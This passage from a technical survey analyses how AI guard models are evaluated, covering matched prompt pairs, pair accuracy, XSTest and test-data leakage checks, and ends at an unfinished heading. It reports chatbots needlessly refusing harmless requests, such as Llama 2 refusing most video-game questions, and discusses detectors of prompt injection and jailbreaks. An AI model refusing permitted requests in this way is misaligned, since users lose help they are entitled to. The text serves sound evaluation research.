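Islam and Surdeanu's LEG may have caught requests on the topics withheld from its training by recognising their purpose or by reacting to alarming words. A test of only unsafe prompts cannot show which explanation is right. Adding safe prompts helps only if they contain similar words.

### Why ordinary safe prompts are too easy

Many evaluations compare clearly harmful prompts with everyday ones. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) tests a fast prompt classifier on 2,568 harmful prompts from three collections of attacks and 2,000 safe prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests for facts, stories, code and advice. A classifier that flagged every prompt with an alarming word would probably do well, because few everyday requests contain one. The safe training prompts also came from AlpacaEval, so a classifier could learn AlpacaEval's style and flag everything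 else.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that HERALD, a detector that works from a model's internal activations, wrongly flags fewer than 1.5% of harmless prompts on average across seven sets. It flagged none of the programming and maths problems, which rarely mention anything dangerous, and between 3% and 6% of a set of general instructions, depending on the underlying model. These figures can help a developer estimate how often the detector would interrupt ordinary work, but they are weak evidence about how it treats harmless prompts that mention danger, such as a nurse asking which painkillers are dangerous together.

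The video game forum would have the same problem if its safe test prompts were all about graphics settings. A model that flagged any prompt containing "aimbot" or "throw" would score well until the forum added questions from moderators about detecting aimbots.

### Pair accuracy

A model can't use the easy cue to tell apart the prompts in a matched pair, such as the forum's two questions about seeing through walls. If it flags any mention of walls, it will give both questions the same label and get one wrong.

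Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model labels both prompts correctly. On 100 pairs, a classifier that flags all 200 prompts has 100% recall and 50% accuracy. Its pair accuracy is 0% because it mislabels the safe prompt in every pair. The table compares it with three other invented classifiers.

| Classifier | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
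| Flags every prompt | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Flags both prompts in 70 pairs and neither in 30 | 70% | 70% | 50% | 0% |
| Flips a coin for each prompt | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Misses 20 unsafe prompts and flags 20 safe ones | 80% | 20% | 80% | 60% to 80% |

The coin-flipper's figures are averages. It gets a quarter of the pairs right by luck, so a pair accuracy of 25% is no better than chance. The last classifier's pair accuracy depends on where its errors fall. If it gets both prompts wrong in the same 20 pairs, it still gets 80 pairs right, but if its 40 errors fall in 40 different pairs, it gets only 60 right. In general,

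recall − false positive rate ≤ pair accuracy ≤ the smaller of recall and (1 − false positive rate).

These limits allow a rough estimate when researchers report only the two rates. The seed queries in BabelSafe, the multilingual test from Zhao and colleagues, are close to ideal for this because each safe query is an unsafe query with the fewest possible changes to give it an acceptable purpose. In the table, gpt-oss-safeguard and the larger BabelGuard were given the relevant rule. The last column is calculated from the two rates.

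| Guard model | F1 | Recall | False positive rate | Possible pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 0.48 | 46% | 46% | 0% to 46% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.50 | 34% | 3% | 31% to 34% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 0.61 | 44% | 6% | 38% to 44% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 0.85 | 94% | 27% | 67% to 73% |
| BabelGuard, 1.5B | 0.85 | 83% | 13% | 70% to 83% |
| BabelGuard, 7B | 0.97 | 99% | 6% | 93% to 94% |

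The ranges assume that every query still has its partner. Zhao and colleagues discarded queries on which their labelling models disagreed, so some of the remaining queries may have no partner.

The smallest Llama Guard 3, the 1B version, flags safe and unsafe queries equally often, so its flags don't help tell them apart. Its F1 is still almost the same as that of the 8B version, which rarely flags a safe query. F1 is even more misleading on the refined queries, which are formal enquiries. The 1B version scores 0.47 on these, but it flags 45% of the safe queries and 47% of the unsafe ones, which is barely better than guessing. The 8B version flags almost nothing and scores 0.06.

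gpt-oss-safeguard and the smaller BabelGuard have the same F1 for different reasons. gpt-oss-safeguard catches more of the unsafe seed queries but wrongly flags twice as many safe ones. A simple keyword rule cannot explain this, because it flags almost none of the refined safe queries, which also mention prohibited conduct.

### XSTest and its successors

The best-known test of this kind is XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which is designed to find chatbots that refuse harmless questions. It has 250 safe prompts, 25 of each of ten kinds. Some use a word with two meanings, as in "execute a plan", or an alarming verb with a harmless target, as in killing weeds. Others use figures of speech, place violence in a video game, ask for a definition or concern a historical event. Two kinds involve either discrimination against a nonsensical group (one prompt asks why white grapes should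 not have children) or nonsensical discrimination against a real group. The rest are privacy questions about public or fictional figures.

The researchers wrote the prompts by hand, with some help from dictionaries and GPT-4, and made small edits to the safe prompts to produce 200 unsafe contrasts. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". In six of the kinds, each safe prompt has its own unsafe partner, which gives 150 pairs. The other four kinds, about discrimination and privacy, have one unsafe prompt for every two safe ones.

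With its original system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about safe contexts such as video games and partly refused the other one. It often recognised that a question was about a game and refused anyway, so misunderstood words don't explain all of its refusals. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14%. The model itself hadn't changed, so the drop is not evidence about what it had learned to recognise.

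Röttger and colleagues attribute the needless refusals to "lexical overfitting", excessive sensitivity to particular words or phrases. A low refusal rate on safe prompts isn't enough on its own. An early Mistral model refused almost none of them, but it also complied with more of the unsafe prompts than any other model tested.

GPT-4 did far better, refusing all but one of the unsafe prompts. Most of its mistakes on safe prompts concerned the privacy of fictional characters. If a partial refusal of a safe prompt counts as an error, these results imply that GPT-4 got at least 147 of XSTest's 150 one-to-one pairs right, a pair accuracy of 98%, so the pairs were already easy for the best chatbot of 2023. Llama 2 with its system prompt could have got at most 53 right, or 35%.

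Guard models are usually much smaller and still make mistakes on these prompts. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared a dozen guard models with their own, LLaDA-Guard. They used XSTest and only the prompts marked harmless from PHTest, a set of automatically generated prompts that sound harmful.

| Guard model | F1 on XSTest | PHTest prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
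| WildGuard, 7B | 94.6 | 23.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 90.8 | 19.8% |
| LLaDA-Guard, 8B | 88.8 | 12.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 88.4 | 5.2% |
| Granite Guardian, 5B | 85.5 | 26.7% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 83.4 | 6.8% |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 79.9 | 72.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 27B | 41.2 | 2.0% |

ShieldGemma's F1 on XSTest is 41.2, well below the 61.5 that a model would get by flagging every prompt. It wrongly flags few PHTest prompts because it flags few prompts of any kind.

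WildGuard has the highest F1 on XSTest but wrongly flags almost a quarter of the PHTest prompts. Its F1 implies that it wrongly flagged at most 23 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, or about 9%. PHTest may be harder, but the gap is probably also due to WildGuard's training set, which includes safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and follow XSTest's ten patterns. Its XSTest score therefore partly measures familiarity with those patterns. LLaDA-Guard may have a smaller advantage of the same kind, because about 29% of its training data came from WildGuardMix.

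*HALOGUARD 1.0* lists even more XSTest-related material among its sources of style and difficult examples, with 9,928 "XSTest safe" and 11,035 "XSTest unsafe" records. XSTest has only 450 prompts, so most of these records must be variants or other derived material. The developers did not include XSTest among their seven public tests, and a high score on XSTest would not be evidence that HaloGuard's recognition of risk transfers to new prompts.

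A guard's false positive rate on these tests also depends on its cut-off. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) set Qwen3Guard's cut-off so that it flagged 1% of a large sample of WildChat prompts. At that cut-off, it flagged only 0.4% of XSTest's safe prompts. A higher cut-off also makes a guard miss more unsafe prompts, so a false positive rate means little without recall at the same cut-off.

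### Revealing a prompt piece by piece

Pair accuracy shows that a model has made a mistake but not which words caused it. To look for those words, Lek and colleagues showed guard models the first tenth of each XSTest prompt, then the first two tenths, and so on, and recorded the probability of "unsafe" at each step. A model that bases its estimate on the whole request should usually change it gradually as informative words appear.

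In several guard models, including WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, the estimated probability that a prompt was unsafe often rose sharply from low to near certain when a short fragment appeared. In one example about a fictional character's credit card details, the phrase "credit card details" had the most influence on the judgement, and moving it within the sentence could reverse the label.

Lek and colleagues blame the usual training method, which rewards a guard only for predicting the right label and allows it to ignore most of the prompt. They designed LLaDA-Guard to compare how well each label accounts for all of the words. Its score is

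score = log *p*(prompt | unsafe) − log *p*(prompt | safe).

If the words are more probable under the unsafe label than under the safe one, the score is positive and the model flags the prompt. The model's probabilities changed more smoothly as the prompts got longer.

A jump can be reasonable. "How do I kill" is a worrying way to begin a question, and a good guard might give it a high probability of harm until "a Python process" follows. Cases where the probability stays high after the harmless ending are more revealing. Lek and colleagues plot the jumps but don't count how many end in a wrong label. Their results on whole prompts also weaken the link between smooth changes and correct labels, since WildGuard and Qwen3Guard both have a higher F1 on XSTest than LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard's F1 on XSTest was 88.6 when it predicted the label directly and 88.8 with the new score. The new score helped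 much more when the model judged chatbots' responses.

Another test used NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing different numbers of words typical of prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions). Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 2 of 113 prompts with one such word and 12 of 113 with three, as would be expected if it relied on individual words. Qwen3Guard's count rose from 0 to 4 and WildGuard's from 1 to 3, but these increases are small enough that they could be due to chance. LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the prompts.

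Similar shortcuts can affect a guard's judgement of responses. Lek and colleagues attached the same safe response to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one, and asked guards to label only the response. Changing the prompt raised the share of responses that Qwen3Guard called unsafe by 42 percentage points, compared with 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested nine guard variants from six families for another shortcut, in which a guard judges a harmful response safe because it contains the language of refusal. They found this shortcut to be widespread but uneven.

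### What safe examples change in training

If a guard has learned to react to alarming words, developers can try to correct this by training it on safe prompts that contain those words. Karne's experiments show that the result depends heavily on which prompts they add.

Karne took 647 harmful requests from public tests and used a language model to rewrite each one at three levels of directness while keeping its purpose. Two other models and two human annotators checked that the purpose had not changed. These versions are the reverse of a matched pair, because the wording changes and the correct label stays the same. Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the most direct versions but only 40% of the most indirect ones, so its labels depended strongly on how direct the wording was.

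Karne then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of these requests with different safe prompts and tested it on the rest. In the table, recall on indirect requests was measured on 105 held-out requests that Gemma 4, an answering model, had complied with. All figures are averages of three training runs. For each run, Karne reset the cut-off to flag 1% of ordinary WildChat prompts.

| Training examples | Recall, indirect requests | Safe indirect prompts flagged | XSTest safe prompts flagged | Average recall, 24 other tests |
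|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44.2% |
| A: original harmful requests, ordinary safe prompts | 42.2% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46.1% |
| A plus unmatched look-alikes | 3.5% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33.4% |
| B: harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary safe prompts | 97.8% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64.0% |
| C: harmful and safe prompts in three wordings | 88.9% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55.3% |
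| C plus unmatched look-alikes | 91.4% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44.1% |
| C plus safe prompts with alarming words, and a limit on change | 87.6% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52.4% |

Training set A resembles the easy tests at the start of this section, combining harmful requests with everyday prompts. Training on it raised the number of wrongly flagged XSTest prompts from about 1 to about 34 out of 250. None of its safe prompts contained alarming words, so the guard learned to treat such words as evidence of harm. This problem did not show up on ordinary WildChat prompts, where the false positive rate fell from 1.4% to 0.6%.

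The unmatched look-alikes were 1,350 safe prompts that sound risky, taken from the public OR-Bench collection. Adding them to set A reduced false positives on XSTest but also cut the guard's recall on indirect requests from 42.2% to 3.5%. Karne's explanation is that many of these look-alikes approach a sensitive subject indirectly, as disguised attacks do, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as safe whatever its purpose. A developer who checked only the false positive rate on XSTest would have seen an improvement and missed the drop in recall.

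Training set B caused the opposite error. Only its harmful prompts were worded indirectly, so the guard began treating indirect wording as a sign of harm and flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts written that way. Rewriting the safe prompts at the same three levels in set C cut this rate to 1.1%, though recall on the indirect requests fell by about nine points. This is good evidence for including both safe and harmful examples of each style in the training data. Average recall on the 24 other tests also stayed 11 points above the original guard's, so the benefit was not limited to Karne's own rewrites.

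The experiment in the last row is the closest to training on matched pairs. Karne took safe requests with alarming words, wrote them at all three levels of directness and added them to set C. False alarms on XSTest fell by about half, with little change in recall on the indirect requests. But Karne also penalised the model when its scores on safe prompts moved away from the original guard's, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the new examples from that of the penalty. The guard also became worse at catching persuasive attacks, and it still flagged about 12 times as many of XSTest's safe prompts as it had before any fine-tuning.

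Even these safe prompts share only style and some vocabulary with the harmful ones. They are not counterparts of particular harmful requests, unlike the forum's question about detecting a player who throws matches. To test matched pairs directly, researchers could train one guard on such counterparts and another on the same number of safe prompts with similar wording but different topics. If the first guard had a higher pair accuracy on topics absent from both training sets, it would have learned something general from the close matching.

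### Where matched pairs can mislead

When a language model writes both prompts in a pair, the text can contain clues to which one is safe. In BabelSafe, the refined safe query is always a rewrite of the refined unsafe one, so the extra round of rewriting may leave traces that a guard can learn. Writing the safe version first in half of the pairs would make these traces less useful for predicting the label.

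Matching safe and unsafe responses on length and tone doesn't remove every clue to the label. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite 1,000 unsafe responses as safe ones with the same length, tone, structure and level of detail. Qwen3-8B had written the unsafe responses, so which model wrote a response still predicts its label perfectly. They used these responses only for testing, so BabelGuard couldn't have learned the clue from them, but a future guard trained on similar material could.

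A single prompt also may not reveal its purpose. On the forum, "How do I stop the anti-cheat from scanning my files?" could come from a cheater or from a player who cares about privacy. Röttger and colleagues avoided this problem by writing only clearly safe prompts and clearly unsafe contrasts, so a good score on XSTest doesn't show how a guard handles ambiguous prompts.

BabelSafe includes more matched pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. Individual human annotators agreed with its labels 81.6% of the time overall and 88.1% on seed queries. If the annotators saw equal numbers of safe and unsafe seed queries, one annotator would label both prompts correctly in at most about 88% of the pairs. The larger BabelGuard does so in 93% or 94%. It may apply the rules more consistently than a typical annotator, but it was also trained on labels from the same group of models that labelled the test. Some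 of its lead could come from learning those models' labelling patterns.

A guard can also learn what matched pairs usually look like. Many of XSTest's safe prompts combine an alarming verb with a harmless object in one short question. A guard could learn that "kill" is acceptable before a computing term or a garden pest, and that "steal" is acceptable in a game, without learning to judge the purpose of requests in general. It would still do well on new pairs of the same design.

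Adding a second pair that reverses the clue makes the test harder. A guard that has learned to treat "stop" as a sign that a prompt is safe will label the forum's original pair about walls correctly, but it will also mislabel "How do I stop the moderators noticing that I see through walls?" as safe. The forum can pair that request with "How do I help the moderators notice players who see through walls?" and count the set as correct only if the guard labels all four prompts correctly. Neither "walls" nor "stop" predicts the label in this set, and a guard that guesses at random will get only one set in 16 right on average.

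## Newly written prompts and checks for leaked test data

Most public safety tests have been online for some time, so a developer can accidentally include test prompts in a guard model's training set. Researchers can avoid this by writing new prompts. They can also search the training data for copies of test prompts, or check whether the model can reproduce them.

### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

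Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from published collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks and everyday conversation. Young created the other 145 for the study, framing them as professional requests.

Young compares nine of the models on public and newly written prompts, and all nine were less accurate on the new ones. The 8B version of Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that public test prompts may have leaked into training data, and recommends judging guard models mainly by how well they generalise.

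However, 800 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmful, compared with 135 of the 145 new ones. A guard that never flagged anything would be right on 38.5% of the public prompts (500 of 1,300) and 6.9% of the new ones (10 of 145). Its accuracy would fall by almost 32 points even though it had memorised nothing. The mix of prompts distorts accuracy much as it distorts F1.

### Counting only the harmful prompts

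Young also reports each model's accuracy on all harmful prompts, public and new together, which allows a fairer comparison. Qwen3Guard correctly labelled 767 of the 935 harmful prompts (82.0%) and 49 of the 145 new prompts (33.8%). Young doesn't report how many of those 49 were safe prompts, but the number must be between 0 and 10. The table shows the calculation for both extremes for Qwen3Guard and for the 8B version of Llama Guard 3, which correctly labelled 204 harmful prompts in all and 36 of the new prompts.

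| | Qwen3Guard, all 10 new safe prompts right | Qwen3Guard, all 10 wrong | Llama Guard 3, all 10 right | Llama Guard 3, all 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New harmful prompts caught, of 135 | 49 − 10 = 39 (28.9%) | 49 (36.3%) | 36 − 10 = 26 (19.3%) | 36 (26.7%) |
| Public harmful prompts caught, of 800 | 767 − 39 = 728 (91.0%) | 767 − 49 = 718 (89.8%) | 204 − 26 = 178 (22.3%) | 204 − 36 = 168 (21.0%) |
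| Gap in points | 62.1 | 53.5 | 3.0 | −5.7 |

Qwen3Guard's gap is still very large. Llama Guard's reported 26-point gap almost disappears, because the model detects only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. It labels 97% of safe prompts correctly, so most of its apparent drop came from the shortage of safe prompts in the new set.

The same calculation changes the picture for several other models.

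| Guard model | Reported gap | Gap on harmful prompts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8B | 40.6 | 22 to 31 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 38.6 | 18 to 27 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 9.9 | 3 to 12 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |

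WildGuard is missing because its published scores are slightly inconsistent, though its gap is probably between 39 and 48 points. The calculation for the others uses Young's stated total of 510 safe prompts. His listed sources add up to 610, but only 510 reproduces his results.

A guard model can have a small gap without generalising well, because one that guessed at random would have no gap. Young singles out Granite Guardian 3.2 as the model that generalises best, but it catches only about half of the harmful prompts in each set.

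Granite Guardian's score has another problem. Young reports that it let through 12.5% of the harmful prompts but labelled only 49.9% of them correctly. More than a third were neither caught nor let through, probably because Young's scoring program couldn't find a verdict in the answer. In 11.1% of its responses, the model answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of labelling it. Its accuracy may therefore have stayed steady partly because it gave unusable answers at a steady rate.

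### Is Qwen3Guard's drop due to memory?

The mix of prompts doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's drop, so it is worth asking how much leakage would. Suppose the new prompts are as hard as the public ones, and Qwen3Guard catches 33% of harmful prompts that it hasn't seen and 100% of those it has. If a share *c* of the public harmful prompts had leaked into its training data, its recall on them would be

recall = *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.33.

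A recall of about 90% requires *c* to be about 0.85, which means Qwen3Guard would need to have memorised about 680 of the 800 public prompts.

That is a lot, but it is possible. Two public collections of jailbreaks supplied 700 of the 800, and developers train on such material. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) trained a version of their detector on jailbreaks from the source that supplied 500 of Young's prompts. Nobody has shown that Qwen3Guard's developers did the same.

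The new prompts are also harder, and the calculation does not adjust for this. JailbreakBench, one of the public sources, states its harmful requests openly, and the ten models' combined error rate on its prompts ranged from 8.9% to 27.8% across categories. Young's prompts place the request in a plausible professional setting, and the error rate on the hardest group was 96.8%. He acknowledges that he may have favoured styles of attack he expected to work.

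In Karne's experiment, Qwen3Guard caught far more direct versions of the same requests than indirect ones, which suggests that this difference in wording matters a great deal. All of those versions were new text, so Qwen3Guard can recognise harmful requests in new sentences, at least when the wording is plain. The requests came from public tests, so Qwen3Guard may have been trained on some of their subjects. Still, indirect wording could account for much of the drop that Young found. Models that answer requests may have a similar weakness, since a model that has learned to refuse a request won't necessarily refuse a natural rephrasing of it.

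Some of the labels are also debatable. One of Young's examples of a harmful prompt asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving away information or access). A company training its staff might ask the same question. The annotators agreed closely on the new prompts (kappa 0.89), but this shows only that they interpreted the prompts in the same way. The guard models follow their own policies, so a model that lets this question through may be applying its policy correctly.

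Young says his results can't prove contamination. He lists other possible causes, including a change in the kind of text and overfitting to the style of public prompts. A new test could separate the effect of memorization from the effect of difficulty only if its prompts were about as plain as the public ones.

Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8% when he gave it seven different sets of instructions. This result fits memorisation as well as it fits an understanding of harm, because he changed only the text around each prompt, and a guard that had memorised the prompts would recognise them under any instructions. He takes the result as a sign that Qwen3Guard understands harm.

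### A perfect score and a score of zero

Neves and colleagues compared GuardNet, a small detector of jailbreaks and prompt injection, with several other detectors. One of these, protectai-v2, had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for the study, but 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 requests from JailbreakBench. The researchers say that the first test overlaps with public data and that the second was new to every detector, and they treat the contrast as evidence of memorisation.

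A simpler explanation is that protectai-v2 may have been trained to detect prompt injection rather than harmful requests. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites a detector from the company ProtectAI as a model fine-tuned to detect prompt injection, and treats jailbreaking as a different kind of attack. JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests, half of them harmful, with no hidden instructions to detect. If protectai-v2 is that detector or a closely related model, it should flag hardly any of these requests. It flagged none of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. The 50 generated prompts, however, include prompt injections.

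Shi and colleagues tested ProtectAI's detector on its intended task using AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The detector missed 22% of the texts with hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 28% of the clean ones. These results are mediocre, but a detector that could only recognise memorised examples would probably have missed far more.

The score of 0.000 also cannot be what Neves and colleagues call it, the best F1 at any cut-off. A low enough cut-off would flag all 200 requests, and because half of them are harmful, the F1 would be 0.667. The reported score must therefore come from a fixed cut-off or an incomplete search. They also report an AUROC of 0.600, which means that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its scores carry a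 little information about harm, which an F1 of zero does not reflect.

GuardNet itself scores 0.92 on the 50 prompts and 0.71 on JBB-Behaviors. The JBB-Behaviors score is only slightly better than flagging everything would achieve, and GuardNet wrongly flags 53% of the harmless requests at that cut-off. The score on the 50 prompts also depends heavily on the cut-off, falling to 0.77 at the usual value of 0.5. Neves and colleagues warn against choosing a cut-off on the test data because it inflates the score.

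Neves and colleagues assumed that their generated prompts overlapped with public data because language models can reproduce well-known attacks, but they didn't measure the overlap. They also treated JBB-Behaviors as unseen, while Young counted JailbreakBench among the public tests that guard models may have memorised. The same prompts can be in one model's training data but not another's, so researchers have to check each model separately.

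### Searching for shared words

The easiest check is to look for test prompts that share most of their words with a training prompt. Islam and Surdeanu used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two prompts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. It is 0 for prompts with no words in common and 1 for prompts with the same set of words. They compared each test prompt with every prompt in another dataset's training set and kept the highest value.

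Most of the values were low, and they conclude that the datasets overlap little. But a low typical value doesn't rule out a group of leaked prompts. When they compared the AEGIS 2.0 test with WildGuardMix's training set, 58% of the test prompts scored below 0.3, while 10.2% scored 0.9 or more, which makes them copies or near copies. The share scoring that high was still 8.8% when they compared pairs of neighbouring words, which takes some account of word order.

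A leak of this size has a limited effect on the total score. If a guard classifies 82% of the test prompts correctly, including all of the 10.2% that are near copies, it is right on about 80% of the rest, so removing the copies would lower its score by about two points. Leaked prompts distort a comparison between guards more when one has trained on far more of them than another.

Jaccard similarity misses paraphrases, as does the MinHash filter that Rao and colleagues used. Suppose the video game forum's training set contains "How do I see through walls in ranked matches?" The test prompt "My opponents hide too well, what would let me watch them anyway?" shares no words with it, so their similarity is 0. "How do I report players who see through walls in ranked matches?" shares nine of its twelve words with the training prompt and scores 0.75, though it has the opposite purpose and label.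 A search for leaked prompts would miss the paraphrase and might remove the safe question.

### Searching for similar meanings

Researchers can catch more paraphrases by comparing meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For two vectors *a* and *b*, the usual measure is cosine similarity,

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|),

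which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For each test example, the researcher finds the training example with the highest similarity, called its nearest neighbour.

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) used this check on a guard model that judges AI agents' actions. They trained it on 7,000 generated examples and tested it on five sets from other sources. The table shows how closely the test examples resembled their nearest neighbours in the training data.

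| Text compared | Highest similarity | Test examples below 0.90, by test set |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | 0.92 | 99.7% to 100% |
| Instruction and descriptions of the agent's tools | 0.93 | 85.8% to 99.5% |
| Tool descriptions alone | 0.97 | 71.3% to 100% |

Copied instructions seem to be rare. The tools are much more alike, but this may be harmless, since two descriptions of an email program will resemble each other whoever wrote them. To test whether the similarity had helped, Zheng and colleagues removed the training examples that used a tool whose similarity to any test tool exceeded 0.90. This reduced the first stage of training from 3,000 examples to 2,814. They then trained a new model on the remaining data.

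| Test set | Accuracy, all examples | Accuracy, filtered examples |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Bench-Dojo | 91.3% | 94.3% |
| TS-Bench-Harm | 73.8% | 71.4% |
| ATBench | 64.1% | 67.2% |
| R-Judge | 87.4% | 90.6% |

Average accuracy rose slightly, from 79.2% to 80.9%. The rise is probably due to chance, since removing training examples shouldn't normally help and Zheng and colleagues compare only one model of each kind. The experiment is still more informative than the similarity figures, because a model that depended on familiar tools should have done worse without them.

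But the result covers only the overlap that the filter removed. The limit of 0.90 is arbitrary, and a tool with a similarity of 0.89 stayed in training. For ATBench, the average similarity between a test instruction and its nearest neighbour in the first-stage training set was 0.74, compared with 0.78 within that training set. ATBench's instructions are therefore almost as close to the training data as the training examples are to one another, even though few are copies. One reason may be that the training data was generated with tools and risk types based on ATBench's, a similarity that a filter for copies will not remove.

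Zheng and colleagues also have evidence that the model doesn't depend on copies. They trained one version on examples from only two of ATBench's eight sources of risk, such as instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. On records from the other six, its accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 76.8% after training on all eight and 49.6% with no such training. That version's training data had no examples from the six withheld sources, so leaked examples of them can't explain the improvement.

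A search of StepGuard's 7,000 training examples also can't rule out leaked test data, whatever threshold is used. StepGuard began as Qwen3-4B, a general language model already trained on a huge amount of other text, which could have included a public safety test.

### Completing a prompt from its opening

When researchers can't see a model's training data, they can check whether the model can reproduce the test. PromptArmor uses general models such as GPT-4.1 to detect and remove instructions hidden in an agent's input. On AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 missed only 0.13% of the texts with hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 0.56% of the clean ones. Because these error rates were so low, Shi and colleagues wanted to rule out that GPT-4.1 had memorized the test.

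They split each AgentDojo text at a random point, gave GPT-4.1 the first part and compared its continuation with the real ending. They measured similarity using edit distance, which counts the small changes needed to turn one text into another, and treated a text as memorised if the similarity was above 0.6. The average was 0.34, and 3.5% of the texts were above the threshold, so they conclude that GPT-4.1 probably hadn't memorised the test.

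The few high scores may not be signs of memorization either, because a model can guess the end of a predictable sentence it has never seen. A comparison with newly written texts in the same style would have shown how often guesses pass the limit. The check can also miss real exposure, because a model may have learned that a certain kind of message is an attack, which is enough to raise its test score, without being able to repeat the message word for word. Safety training could also make a model refuse to complete a harmful text that it has memorized.

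Shi and colleagues also point out that PromptArmor works with GPT-3.5, which is older than AgentDojo. With GPT-3.5 it missed 15.7% of the contaminated texts and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the clean ones. This is good evidence that the method can work without knowledge of the test. It doesn't show whether GPT-4.1's much better results come only from its being a more capable model or also from knowledge of the test.

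This test doesn't work on many guard models, because a classifier such as Islam and Surdeanu's LEG produces only labels and can't complete a prompt. A guard that began as a chatbot may still be able to write, but fine-tuning on labels could have changed how it continues a text, so it makes more sense to test the original model before fine-tuning.

### Models that recite the rest of a test

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, examined four such original models, known as base models. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with correct answers, that had not been in the input. One reproduced a spelling mistake from the original test.

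This is stronger evidence than completing a prompt from its opening, because the input contains none of the text that the model recites. Qin and colleagues counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote its complete question, any answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. The table shows the share of items that met this rule on four of the 20 tests.

| Base model | HumanEval (programming) | OpenBookQA (science) | GSM8K (mathematics) | WinoGrande (common sense) |
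|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 12.7% |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 12.6% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 14.4% |

When Qin and colleagues counted every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over all 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place among the four models to last. The lower figure is a pessimistic estimate, since ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them.

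They also repeated an experiment in which other researchers had slightly changed 89 familiar programming tasks. The success rates of two recent models fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and from 83.8% to 68.0%. This comparison controls for difficulty better than Young's because most of each task stays the same, but the changes may still have made some tasks harder.

The study shows that a base model can memorize almost an entire public test, and safety tests are also public. But all 20 tests in the study measure knowledge or ability, so it is not evidence that safety tests have leaked. A developer could run the same check with a safety test before turning a base model into a guard model.

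A result of zero wouldn't prove that the test was absent from the model's training data. The rule doesn't count paraphrases, and a model may have been trained on a test without reproducing it under these conditions. ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval but only 6.1% of HumanEval+, a later version of the same test. This is probably because HumanEval+ has different reference solutions, so even a model that has memorized the problems doesn't meet the rule's criterion.

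The WinoGrande column shows the opposite error. All four models appear to have memorized between 12% and 15% of this test, including the two that reproduce little of the other tests. WinoGrande consists of twin sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one twin in the input can produce the other without having seen it in training. Qin and colleagues therefore don't count these matches as leaks. Safety tests made of matched pairs would cause the same false alarms unless the researchers ignored any match with the partner of a prompt in the input.

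## What the model represents, and whether recognition leads to refusal

The tests described so far judge a model by its labels or its answers. An answer is only indirect evidence of recognition, because a chatbot may fulfil a request it would correctly call harmful if asked, or refuse one it would call harmless. To separate recognition from refusal, researchers examine the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt, or change those numbers and see how its behaviour changes.

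### How researchers train a probe

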